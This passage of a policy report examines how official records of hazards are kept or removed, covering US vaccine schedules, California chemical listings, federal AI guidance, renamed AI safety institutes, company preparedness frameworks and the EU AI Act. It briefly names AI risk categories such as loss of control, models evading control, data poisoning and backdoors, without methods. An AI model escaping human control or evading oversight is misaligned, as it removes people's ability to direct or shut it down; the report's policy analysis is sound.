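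Some of these laws let state officials decide whether to follow ACIP. Hawaii's health department, for instance, "may" adopt the committee's recommendations as rules. Other laws adopt the recommendations automatically. Vermont let pharmacy technicians give vaccines only under ACIP's recommendations "as those recommendations may be updated from time to time". Automatic adoption was a sensible way to keep state law current while states trusted the committee, but it also meant that a health secretary could change the law in dozens of states by replacing the committee's members.

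Colorado had already begun to make its vaccine rules less dependent on ACIP in 2025. One new law made the state board of health responsible for listing school vaccines, after considering the advice of ACIP and four medical societies. Another allowed the insurance commissioner to hold insurers to ACIP's January 2025 recommendations if ACIP later changed them.

### The paediatricians' schedule

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, had issued a joint vaccine schedule with CDC since 1995. On 26 January 2026, three weeks after CDC shortened its list, the academy published its own. The schedule recommends routine immunisation against 18 diseases, including several that CDC had dropped from its universal list (American Academy of Pediatrics, *AAP Releases Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for 2026*, 2026). Twelve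 medical and healthcare organisations formally endorsed it, and more than 230 signed the American College of Chest Physicians' *Statement of support for AAP's immunization schedule* (2026). Stein's *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum* (2026) reports that medical societies also issued their own advice on Covid, flu and RSV (a respiratory virus) for the following winter because there was no federal guidance.

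The health secretary can't dismiss the academy's experts, but the academy, unlike ACIP, has no legal duty to hold open meetings or balance its committees. Kennedy has also criticised it for taking money from vaccine makers. That funding is a fair reason to want full disclosure, but a weaker reason to distrust this schedule, which largely keeps advice that ACIP adopted in public votes before 2025.

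No doctor or insurer has to follow the academy's schedule unless a state gives it legal force.

### What the states adopted

California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance and issued joint recommendations on Covid, flu and RSV vaccines on 17 September 2025, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Newsom signed a law, AB 144, the same day. It uses ACIP's recommendations of 1 January 2025 as a baseline and lets the state health department update them after considering medical societies' advice.

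The California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Immunization Recommendations Under Assembly Bill 144* sets out the legal effects of the department's vaccine recommendations. State-regulated insurance plans must cover the recommended vaccines, people who give them are protected from liability, and pharmacists can give them without a prescription to anyone aged three or older. For children, the department has adopted the 26 January 2026 version of the academy's schedule, so California apparently won't automatically inherit any mistake the academy makes later.

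In the east, nine states and New York City belong to the Northeast Public Health Collaborative, which also follows the academy, according to Kiowa County Press' *States go their own way*. Coverage elsewhere is uneven. The table uses figures for 4 May 2026 from *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), a count by the health policy research organisation KFF. The figures include Washington, D.C., among the Democratic jurisdictions.

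| Governor's party | Other sources for all childhood vaccines | Other sources for some | Still relied on CDC and ACIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Republican | 3 | 2 | 21 |

By August, one more state had departed from ACIP's recommendations on at least one childhood vaccine, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026).

These records seem to be independent of the federal government but not of party politics. In February 2026, after a Democratic governor succeeded a Republican, Virginia announced that it would stop following CDC, News From The States reports. A later governor could presumably reverse such a policy, at least where it has only been announced and not written into statute. Many of the state records also draw on the academy's schedule, so one bad decision by the academy could affect several at once.

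### Insurance and federal money

States changed their advice faster than their insurance laws. In April 2026, 38 states and Washington, D.C., still used ACIP's current recommendations to decide what private insurers must cover, according to KFF's *State Requirements for Private Insurance Coverage of Vaccines* (2026). Comparing the two KFF lists shows that these included 18 of the 30 jurisdictions that had rejected at least some federal vaccine advice. New York was one of the 18, but in May it passed a law separating its vaccine guidance from the federal agencies'.

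This gap has probably caused few patients to lose coverage so far. The March 2026 court ruling mostly restored the older recommendations by suspending the new committee's votes. Even before the ruling, insurers still had to pay for a vaccine after it was moved to "shared clinical decision-making", as KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* explains. Of the seven federal changes KFF examined in December 2025, only two removed a coverage requirement, and three expanded one.

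The insurers' trade association AHIP, whose members cover more than 200 million Americans, also pledged to keep paying for every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of 1 September 2025. The pledge originally ran to the end of 2026, and AHIP has extended it through 2027, according to Recamara in *US insurers back vaccines through 2027 as Trump signs EO*. Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies made a similar commitment. These promises reach more people than any state law does, but they expire, and patients may have no way to enforce them.

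A state law reaches fewer people because a federal statute on employee benefits stops states from dictating what a health plan covers if the employer pays the medical claims itself. Such plans cover 67 percent of people with insurance through an employer, according to KFF.

States also depend on the federal government for many of their vaccines. Its Vaccines for Children programme supplies free doses to more than half of American children. In September 2026 doctors could buy the updated Covid vaccine for privately insured patients, but health officials in five states, including California and New York, confirmed that their states had no doses for the programme. CDC had not opened the ordering system, according to CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children*. The year before, free doses had arrived 40 days after approval.

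The health department replied that Covid circulates all year, so nobody should treat September as a deadline. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why children in the programme should wait longer than other children. California recommended the vaccine for both groups, but only children outside the programme could get it.

Perhaps for these reasons, states with their own schedules still want the federal one back. On 5 October 2026 New York joined 15 other states in asking a federal court in California to restore the recommendations for seven vaccines. The states say in their complaint that CDC's changes will "strain state resources" (quoted in Asbury, *NYS joins lawsuit seeking return of federal schedule for 7 childhood vaccines*, 2026). The federal government may also sue the states. Trump's August executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state vaccine laws that it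 considers inconsistent with parental authority, religious freedom or certain other rights, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Executive Order Cuts Recommended Childhood Vaccines Down to 11* (2026).

### California's chemical assessments

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) has its own toxicologists, so it can produce new assessments as well as preserve old federal advice. It recently published a draft assessment of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, the sterilising gas whose potency EPA now disputes. *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* (Minovi, 2026) reports that the draft reviews the past decade's research and reaches the same conclusions as EPA's 2016 IRIS assessment. Minovi works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes EPA's plan to weaken its limits on sterilising plants.

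The agreement is useful evidence because a different government's scientists did the work and could catch errors in how the first team handled the data. But the two assessments aren't fully independent, since both probably rely heavily on the same study of sterilisation workers, and a second analysis can't correct faults in that study's data.

The draft could also matter outside California. In its proposal on sterilisation plants, EPA called it inappropriate to rely on the IRIS value and asked the public to suggest alternatives. Opponents of the proposal can submit California's analysis, and EPA would have to answer it if it raises a significant point. But the draft does not bind EPA, and a plant in another state need not follow it unless that state adopts it.

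### Proposition 65

California also keeps the chemical list that once included saccharin. Voters created it in 1986 by passing Proposition 65, which requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical. A business need not warn about a carcinogen if it can show that lifetime exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. The law itself is durable because the legislature can amend it only with a two-thirds vote in each house, and only to further its purposes.

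The entries on California's list are less independent than the law itself. A committee of scientists appointed by the governor can add a carcinogen, but many entries rest on the conclusions of outside bodies. California recognises five of these as authorities on cancer: IARC and four federal bodies, which are EPA, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. If a hostile administration withdrew a conclusion that only one federal body had reached, the California entry based on it could be considered for removal. An entry that IARC also supports would be safer.

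Neglect may do more damage than withdrawal. If the federal bodies stop assessing chemicals, California's list will lose several of its sources of new entries, though it won't shrink. The state committee could assess more chemicals itself, but it would need staff to prepare the evidence.

Federal disagreement can also weaken a warning while the hazard stays on a state's list. California listed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2017 because of IARC's classification, which EPA rejects, and growers and manufacturers sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to print the cancer warning violated their freedom of speech, because the claim was scientifically controversial. The court's concern was reasonable, since a shopper could easily take a hazard warning to mean that ordinary use is dangerous. Glyphosate remained on the list without the warning. If EPA comes to doubt that other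 listed chemicals are hazardous, companies will probably use those doubts to challenge their warnings too.

### Copies of deleted data

Private archives can act faster than states. In January 2025 the White House took down a map of the communities facing the most pollution, poverty and climate risk. Three days later a coalition that included EDGI posted an "unofficial but functional copy", according to the National Security Archive's *Disappearing Data* (2025). Librarians and technologists also copy federal websites at the end of every presidential term for the End of Term Web Archive, and the Internet Archive keeps the copies online.

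More than 2,000 datasets disappeared from data.gov, the government's main data catalogue, within weeks of the inauguration. They made up well under 1 percent of the catalogue, and archivists could not yet tell which losses mattered. Saving everything in advance is therefore better than waiting to see what a new administration deletes.

A copy works well for a finished report, because a page on past heat deaths is as accurate on a volunteer's server as on EPA's. It works less well for a map that needs new data every year. EPA has proposed to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires large emitters to report their emissions. Volunteers could save all the past reports but couldn't compel power plants to file new ones. The longer such a copy goes without new data, the more easily opponents can call it obsolete.

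A private copy also lacks official standing. It shows that the government once recognised a hazard, which can help a historian or a plaintiff, but it does not oblige the current government to do anything.

### When federal law blocks a replacement

States can generally limit pollution from a factory more strictly than EPA does, because the Clean Air Act sets a minimum for factories. But Section 209(a) of the Act forbids states to adopt their own emission standards for new vehicles, so that manufacturers do not have to build different cars for different states. This is called preemption, and the 1965 act on cigarette warnings also used it.

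California has a partial exception because it regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. EPA must waive the ban for California unless it finds that the state was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that those standards are inconsistent with section 202(a). Other states can copy California's standards but can't write their own.

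California's power therefore depends on federal permission, which has changed with the party in the White House. EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In spring 2025 Congress voted under the Congressional Review Act to cancel three waivers, including one for a rule that would end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035. The Senate parliamentarian had advised that the Act does not cover waivers. California and ten other states sued on 12 June, the day Trump signed the resolutions. If the cancellations stand, EPA cannot grant substantially the same waivers again.

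Eight months later EPA repealed the endangerment finding and its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations, Rescinds Endangerment Finding* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes EPA's statement that the repeal "does not impact Federal preemption" of vehicle standards. California can still state in its own reports and laws that greenhouse gases are dangerous. But on EPA's reading, the state can't set a standard for new cars on that basis without a waiver, and EPA says it has no power to set one itself.

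EPA has a good textual argument for this result, because section 209(a) bars state standards "relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles whether or not EPA has adopted a standard. States can reply that if Congress did not mean the Act to address global climate change, it probably did not mean the Act to stop states from addressing it. EPA also relies on a separate federal law that bars states from regulating fuel economy. A petrol car's carbon dioxide emissions depend closely on how much fuel it burns, so that law could block state standards even if the states win on the Clean Air Act.

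EPA's position on lawsuits is harder to defend. It argues that the Act still blocks federal common-law claims (suits based on judge-made law instead of a statute) over vehicle emissions, because Congress "delegated to EPA the decision whether and how to regulate" them. That argument is hard to reconcile with its main ground for the repeal. Beveridge & Diamond expects that the courts will have to settle the preemption question too. A ruling against EPA on this point might let some lawsuits proceed, but it would not restore a limit on what new cars emit.

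## AI risk categories in official and company frameworks, and what has been removed

Outside statutes, governments and companies have recorded AI risks mostly in guidance, presidential orders and corporate policies. These records are easier to change than most environmental and health ones, and several have already changed. The changes usually required only a signature or an edit, with no public comment and no realistic prospect of a lawsuit.

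| Record | Level of recognition | What happened | Removal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Advisory guidance, required by a statute | In July 2025 the White House told NIST to delete references to three subjects; NIST is revising the text | Deletion, still pending |
| Executive order on AI (2023) | An order binding federal agencies | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Repeal, without a rulemaking |
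| Work of the US and UK AI safety institutes | Mostly public information and guidance | Both governments renamed their institute in 2025 and changed its remit | Change to the deciding body |
| White House framework for testing frontier models (2026) | None that the public can see | The White House has not published it | None known |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI | Advisory guidance | NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in November 2026 | None: only the name changed |
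| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 | Deletion |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025 | None: an addition |

Executive orders don't fit neatly into the four levels. They can require agencies to act, as a formal finding can, but the next president can revoke them in a day. Company policies are not official recognition, because no public body issues them, although laws in the European Union, California and New York now attach duties to some of them.

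### The instruction to NIST

NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has little power to regulate. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It describes four kinds of work: assigning responsibility for AI risks, identifying them in context, measuring them, and deciding what to do about them.

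NIST's framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be "valid and reliable", meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It should also be safe, able to withstand attacks and failures, open to scrutiny, understandable to its users, protective of privacy, and "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST uses "bias" broadly to include statistical errors from unrepresentative data, such as those of a skin cancer detector trained mostly on pale skin, and notes that bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

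In July 2025 the Trump administration published its national AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. According to FedScoop, it directs the Commerce Department and NIST to revise the framework to remove "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In August 2026 NIST was still displaying the 2023 text, including the part on fairness, under a notice that a revised version was in progress, which repeated the White House's instruction.

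If NIST follows the instruction literally, it may delete little and mostly change wording. The clearest target is a passage on prioritising diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The framework covers the environment mainly through a recommendation that organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running models. Misinformation is more prominent in a companion document on generative AI from July 2024, which lists "information integrity" among twelve risks. NIST could also read the instruction broadly and remove two whole risk categories, fairness and environmental harm, because both are close to the forbidden subjects.

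The plan's reasons are in a section called "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The administration wants government policy to leave room for free expression, and wants the models that agencies buy to be truthful and free of social agendas. On the day the administration released the plan, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The order's main example was an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, when users asked for pictures of them. FedScoop reports that a senior official told reporters DEI was the "main" target of the purchasing rules.

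The example describes a real failure in how a company tried to manage the risk of bias. It is an objection to what toxicologists call risk management, and it doesn't show that the hazard is imaginary. The framework already covers such failures under "valid and reliable".

Tech Policy Press expected digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government should not police speech online, to object to the plan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) points out that the United States had little AI regulation to remove. The free-market think tank R Street supports the plan overall, but its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* describes the provisions against ideological bias as unnecessary regulation.

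### What the 2020 statute protects

NIST is limited in what it can remove because Congress required the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code, NIST's director must work to develop a voluntary framework and "periodically update" it. The framework must define what makes a system trustworthy, "including explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification, interpretability" and any other properties common to all sectors. The same section also directs NIST to support technical standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

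Fairness and bias are both on the statutory list, so a revised framework that omitted them would conflict with the statute. The law gives the White House's three subjects much less protection.

| Possible deletion | Does the statute name it? | Would the law resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness or harmful bias | Yes, both words | Strongly |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | No, though fairness overlaps with it | Weakly; NIST could probably drop the phrase but not the whole subject |
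| Misinformation | No | Hardly at all |
| Climate change or environmental harm | No | Hardly at all |
| Loss of control | No, but it probably falls under safety | Somewhat, since NIST could define safety more narrowly |

Even the protection for bias is incomplete, because Congress told NIST to define the word but did not supply a definition. NIST could keep a section on bias but devote it to political slant, much as CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" above text that contradicts it. It would then be harder to argue that NIST had broken the law, though its separate duty to support bias testing would still be an argument against an extremely narrow definition.

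The statute also sets no deadline for updates, so NIST could leave the revision unfinished for years. It authorised money for this work only through fiscal year 2025, with $93.7 million for that year. Congress can still fund the work without a new authorisation, but the section does not require it to.

The law requires NIST to develop and update the framework "in collaboration with" other public and private organisations. For the 2023 version, NIST held three large workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. If it rewrote the framework without consulting anyone, opponents could argue that it had ignored this requirement, although the law doesn't specify how much collaboration is enough.

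Opponents would also have to persuade a court to hear the case, which could be difficult because the framework is voluntary. Tobacco companies lost their suit over EPA's report on secondhand smoke because the report had no legal consequences. State laws could give the framework such consequences, as workplace labelling rules did for the federal carcinogen list. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to some companies that find their own violations and substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI document or another recognised framework. That wording might help someone sue over a deletion, but it also means that Texas adopts whatever NIST publishes next, much as Vermont's pharmacy rules followed the federal vaccine committee.

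A bill introduced by Representative Ted Lieu (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to apply NIST's framework when they use AI. This would give the framework legal force and make deletions easier to challenge. But it would also give people more reason to try to control the text, and agencies would have to follow the framework even if it were weakened.

### The revoked order on AI

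President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was in force for a much shorter time. Its text in the U.S. Code warned that irresponsible use of AI could displace workers and worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". The order gave agencies dozens of tasks and used a defence production law to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. He did not have to consult the public or show that any of the named harms had become less likely. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. NIST's framework predated Biden's order and rested on a statute, so the revocation did not affect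 it directly.

The Trump administration considered Biden's approach a burden on American companies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the earlier policies "overreaching and harmful" and credits their removal with starting a new era of innovation.

That fact sheet accompanied a June 2026 order in which Trump restored some federal attention to the dangers of advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats the objection to burdensome regulation. But according to a summary of the order, it also sets up a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity and a classified programme for benchmarking AI models. It explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before a company releases a model.

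Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Eastern Mirror reports. His description is fair for cybersecurity, which both presidents treated as a danger from AI. It fits discrimination and disinformation less well, since the June order concentrates on security. The administration restored recognition of the cybersecurity hazard after seventeen months, without a change of government, probably because it thought the hazard important for national security.

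### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways to test them. Neither had a statute of its own, so each government could change its institute's purpose by announcement.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented this as the logical next step and said the institute's work would not change. Kyle had a point, because the institute had worked mainly on dangerous capabilities from the start. Its research agenda of May 2025 also still included topics outside conventional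 security, such as autonomous systems and AI's influence on people.

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which stayed within NIST. He said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and look for "demonstrable" risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to check foreign AI systems for backdoors and malign influence, and to oppose what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

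Researchers can more easily measure whether a model finds software flaws than show that it might one day escape human control. A body that accepts only "demonstrable" risks may therefore tend to exclude the newest categories, whatever its leaders think of them.

Before the renaming, NIST changed the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with the American institute's consortium. In March 2025 Wired reported that the new version no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of members. NIST had also removed references to tools for tracking where digital content comes from and labelling synthetic content. It asked researchers to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The earlier agreement had encouraged research into discrimination by models on the basis of race, sex, age or wealth.

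The deletion was in a research agreement, where few people would notice it. Such an agreement influences which hazards scientists study, even though it is not a list of hazards. If consortium members stop producing tests for discrimination, NIST will later have less evidence to defend the category, even if the statute keeps the word in its framework.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June 2026 order also led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews some advanced models before release. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that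 have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the arrangement's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews. In its complaint, quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, the group calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that advanced models should undergo rigorous tests, but that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and should not choose in secret which models reach the market. The order rules out compulsory approval, so the strength of this criticism depends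 partly on whether companies can refuse a review without suffering for it.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the main documents despite an agreement with the group in September. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, describes the letter and index that the government sent on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, for which the government claims exemptions covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal discussion.

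The claim of privileged discussion seems weak if this is the final text, because courts generally don't let agencies use that exemption to hide policies they have adopted. The claim of classification may be stronger. For example, publishing the details of a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could show developers how to pass it and attackers what to try. The government has less apparent reason to hide a bare list of the harms it tests for.

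Secrecy also makes the framework nearly useless as official recognition. EDGI's volunteers had earlier copies of agencies' climate pages, so they could count the ones that were deleted. But if the White House drops a category from its testing framework, only the officials and companies with access will know, so nobody else can ask why.

### The change from AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In December he explained the change by calling the new name "a much more accurate term". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using "AI" that month.

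The order changes the terminology but not the law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that "super intelligence" covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite old regulations or contracts. They must use the new term on websites and in reports and policy documents. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing statutes.

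NIST quickly adopted the term "super intelligence". In October 2026, its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as a technology risk for organisations to manage. On 9 November, NIST published a draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it announced as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report (NIST, 2026). NIST used to number reports in this series "AI 100-2".

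No attack category seems to have disappeared. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) still includes evasion, data poisoning, privacy breaches and abuse in its keywords, the four types of attack that NIST highlighted in the January 2024 edition. NIST has added an index of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. One of the draft's authors works at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the US and UK governments are still cooperating on this kind of risk.

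The new name could still make one risk category harder to identify. People who study AI mostly use "superintelligence" for a possible system that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field, and many of them consider loss of control over such a system the most serious danger. If an agency uses the same word for a spam filter, it no longer has a short official name for the system they worry about, and anyone who searches federal documents for "superintelligence risk" will mostly find material on ordinary software security.

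A new statutory definition would matter more. Congress required NIST to cover fairness and bias in "artificial intelligence systems". If it replaced that term with a narrower one, super intelligence, NIST might no longer have to cover the simple programs that screen job applicants or set insurance prices, even though the law would still mention fairness and bias.

### Company lists

The leading AI companies keep their own lists of severe risks, which determine what they test for before releasing a model and when they add safeguards. A company can normally revise its list whenever it likes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about closely related categories within about five months of each other.

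OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On 15 April 2025 the company reduced these to three: cybersecurity, biological and chemical capability, and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version tracks a capability only if it creates a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new compared with existing technology, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

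OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures may reduce harm, but they work differently from a tracked category, which requires the company to measure a capability before release and to have safeguards ready if the model crosses a threshold. A misuse investigation normally starts after people are using the product.

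OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological risks and several aspects of autonomy to a new group of "research categories", which it studies without applying the full set of thresholds and safeguards. It did not put persuasion in this group. A research category is easier to restore than one that has been removed, because somebody is still working on it.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The framework calls for a safety case review before the public release of any model that reaches the threshold. A safety case is the company's argument that it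 has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

OpenAI's persuasion category covered convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, which a model can do with honest arguments, while Google DeepMind's category covers only manipulation that could cause severe harm. A company could therefore reject the broader category and accept the narrower one without contradicting itself. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI is still committed to assessing that risk despite deleting its own category.

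## Laws that name AI risks: the European Union, California, New York and Congress

Company policies and presidential orders are easy to withdraw, but removing a risk from a statute normally takes another statute. The main laws that name AI risks are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Congress has considered several such bills but passed none.

| Text | What it names | Who can change the wording |
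|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Uses of AI in eight areas, such as hiring and policing | The European Commission, within limits, or EU legislators |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models | EU legislators |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Drafters convened by the Commission's AI Office |
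| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from weapons, unsupervised crimes or evasion of control | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California | The state legislature |

Only the Commission's power to shorten the high-risk list depends on a finding about the risk itself. Legislators can change any of these laws for any reason, including to help domestic industry.

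### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it.

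The entries describe uses rather than harms. One covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including software that filters job applications. The entry does not mention "discrimination", although the Act's preamble gives discrimination as a reason for including recruitment. This wording may be harder to undermine than the American statute that requires NIST to cover "bias". An official can redefine bias to mean political slant, but would struggle to argue that a program for ranking job applicants is not used for recruitment.

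A company can still judge its own product exempt, but it must document that judgement. Under Article 6, a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The Commission can add exemptions only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that they would cover systems without significant risk, and only if the change doesn't reduce overall protection.

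### Adding and removing entries

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how much harm such systems have already caused, how easily people can reverse the results, and whether the people affected are in a weak position. It cannot add a ninth area, which would need new legislation.

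To remove a use, the Commission must show that the system "no longer poses any significant risks to fundamental rights, health or safety", judged by the same criteria. It must also show that the deletion "does not decrease the overall level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" under EU law. The first condition works like the delisting criteria in US air law, and the second like an anti-backsliding clause.

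These conditions are easier to meet than the one that kept American power plants on the air toxics list, which every plant in the category had to satisfy. The Commission has to judge what counts as a significant risk, and it can point to other EU laws that protect the same people. But the test for removal is still stricter than the test for addition. If a listed use turned out to be less dangerous than everything else on the list but still posed a significant risk, the Commission could not remove it, even though the use would not qualify to be added today.

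The phrase "no longer" could also make it harder to remove a use that legislators had listed by mistake. If the Commission concluded that the use had never been dangerous, an opponent of the removal could argue that nothing had changed. A court would probably not read the phrase so literally, since that would make errors permanent, but the Act would be clearer without it.

Before a removal takes effect, the Commission must consult experts from the member states and then send its decision to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Either can block the decision within three months, a deadline they can extend by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority of at least 72 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Either body can also revoke the Commission's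 power altogether.

If neither objected, a single member state could still ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the removal. The state would not have to show that the removal had injured it. Environmental groups that sued over the US government's pollution maps lost because they could not show such an injury. The Commission doesn't seem to have removed any entry yet, so nobody has tested these protections.

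### Systemic risk and the code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through products that other companies build on a model.

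The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold to keep up with technology, and can also designate models below it. Only new legislation can change the definition of systemic risk, which is broad enough to cover loss of control but doesn't mention it. The preamble gives examples of systemic risk, including biological weapons, disinformation and problems of control, but it creates no duties.

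The specific names are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with help from companies, researchers and campaigners. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: making it easier to attack people with such weapons or to cause accidents with them.
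- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: helping with sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. Earlier drafts put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the drafters removed it before the final version. Companies therefore have to assess discrimination by general-purpose models only if they identify it as a systemic risk themselves.

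The code is much easier to revise than the Act. The AI Office can "encourage and facilitate" a revision, in particular when new technical standards appear, and no rule requires evidence that a risk has become less serious before the drafters drop it. However, the Commission and a board of member states must assess whether a code meets the Act's requirements, which include identifying the types of systemic risk. A code that ignored loss of control might fail that assessment if enough member states objected.

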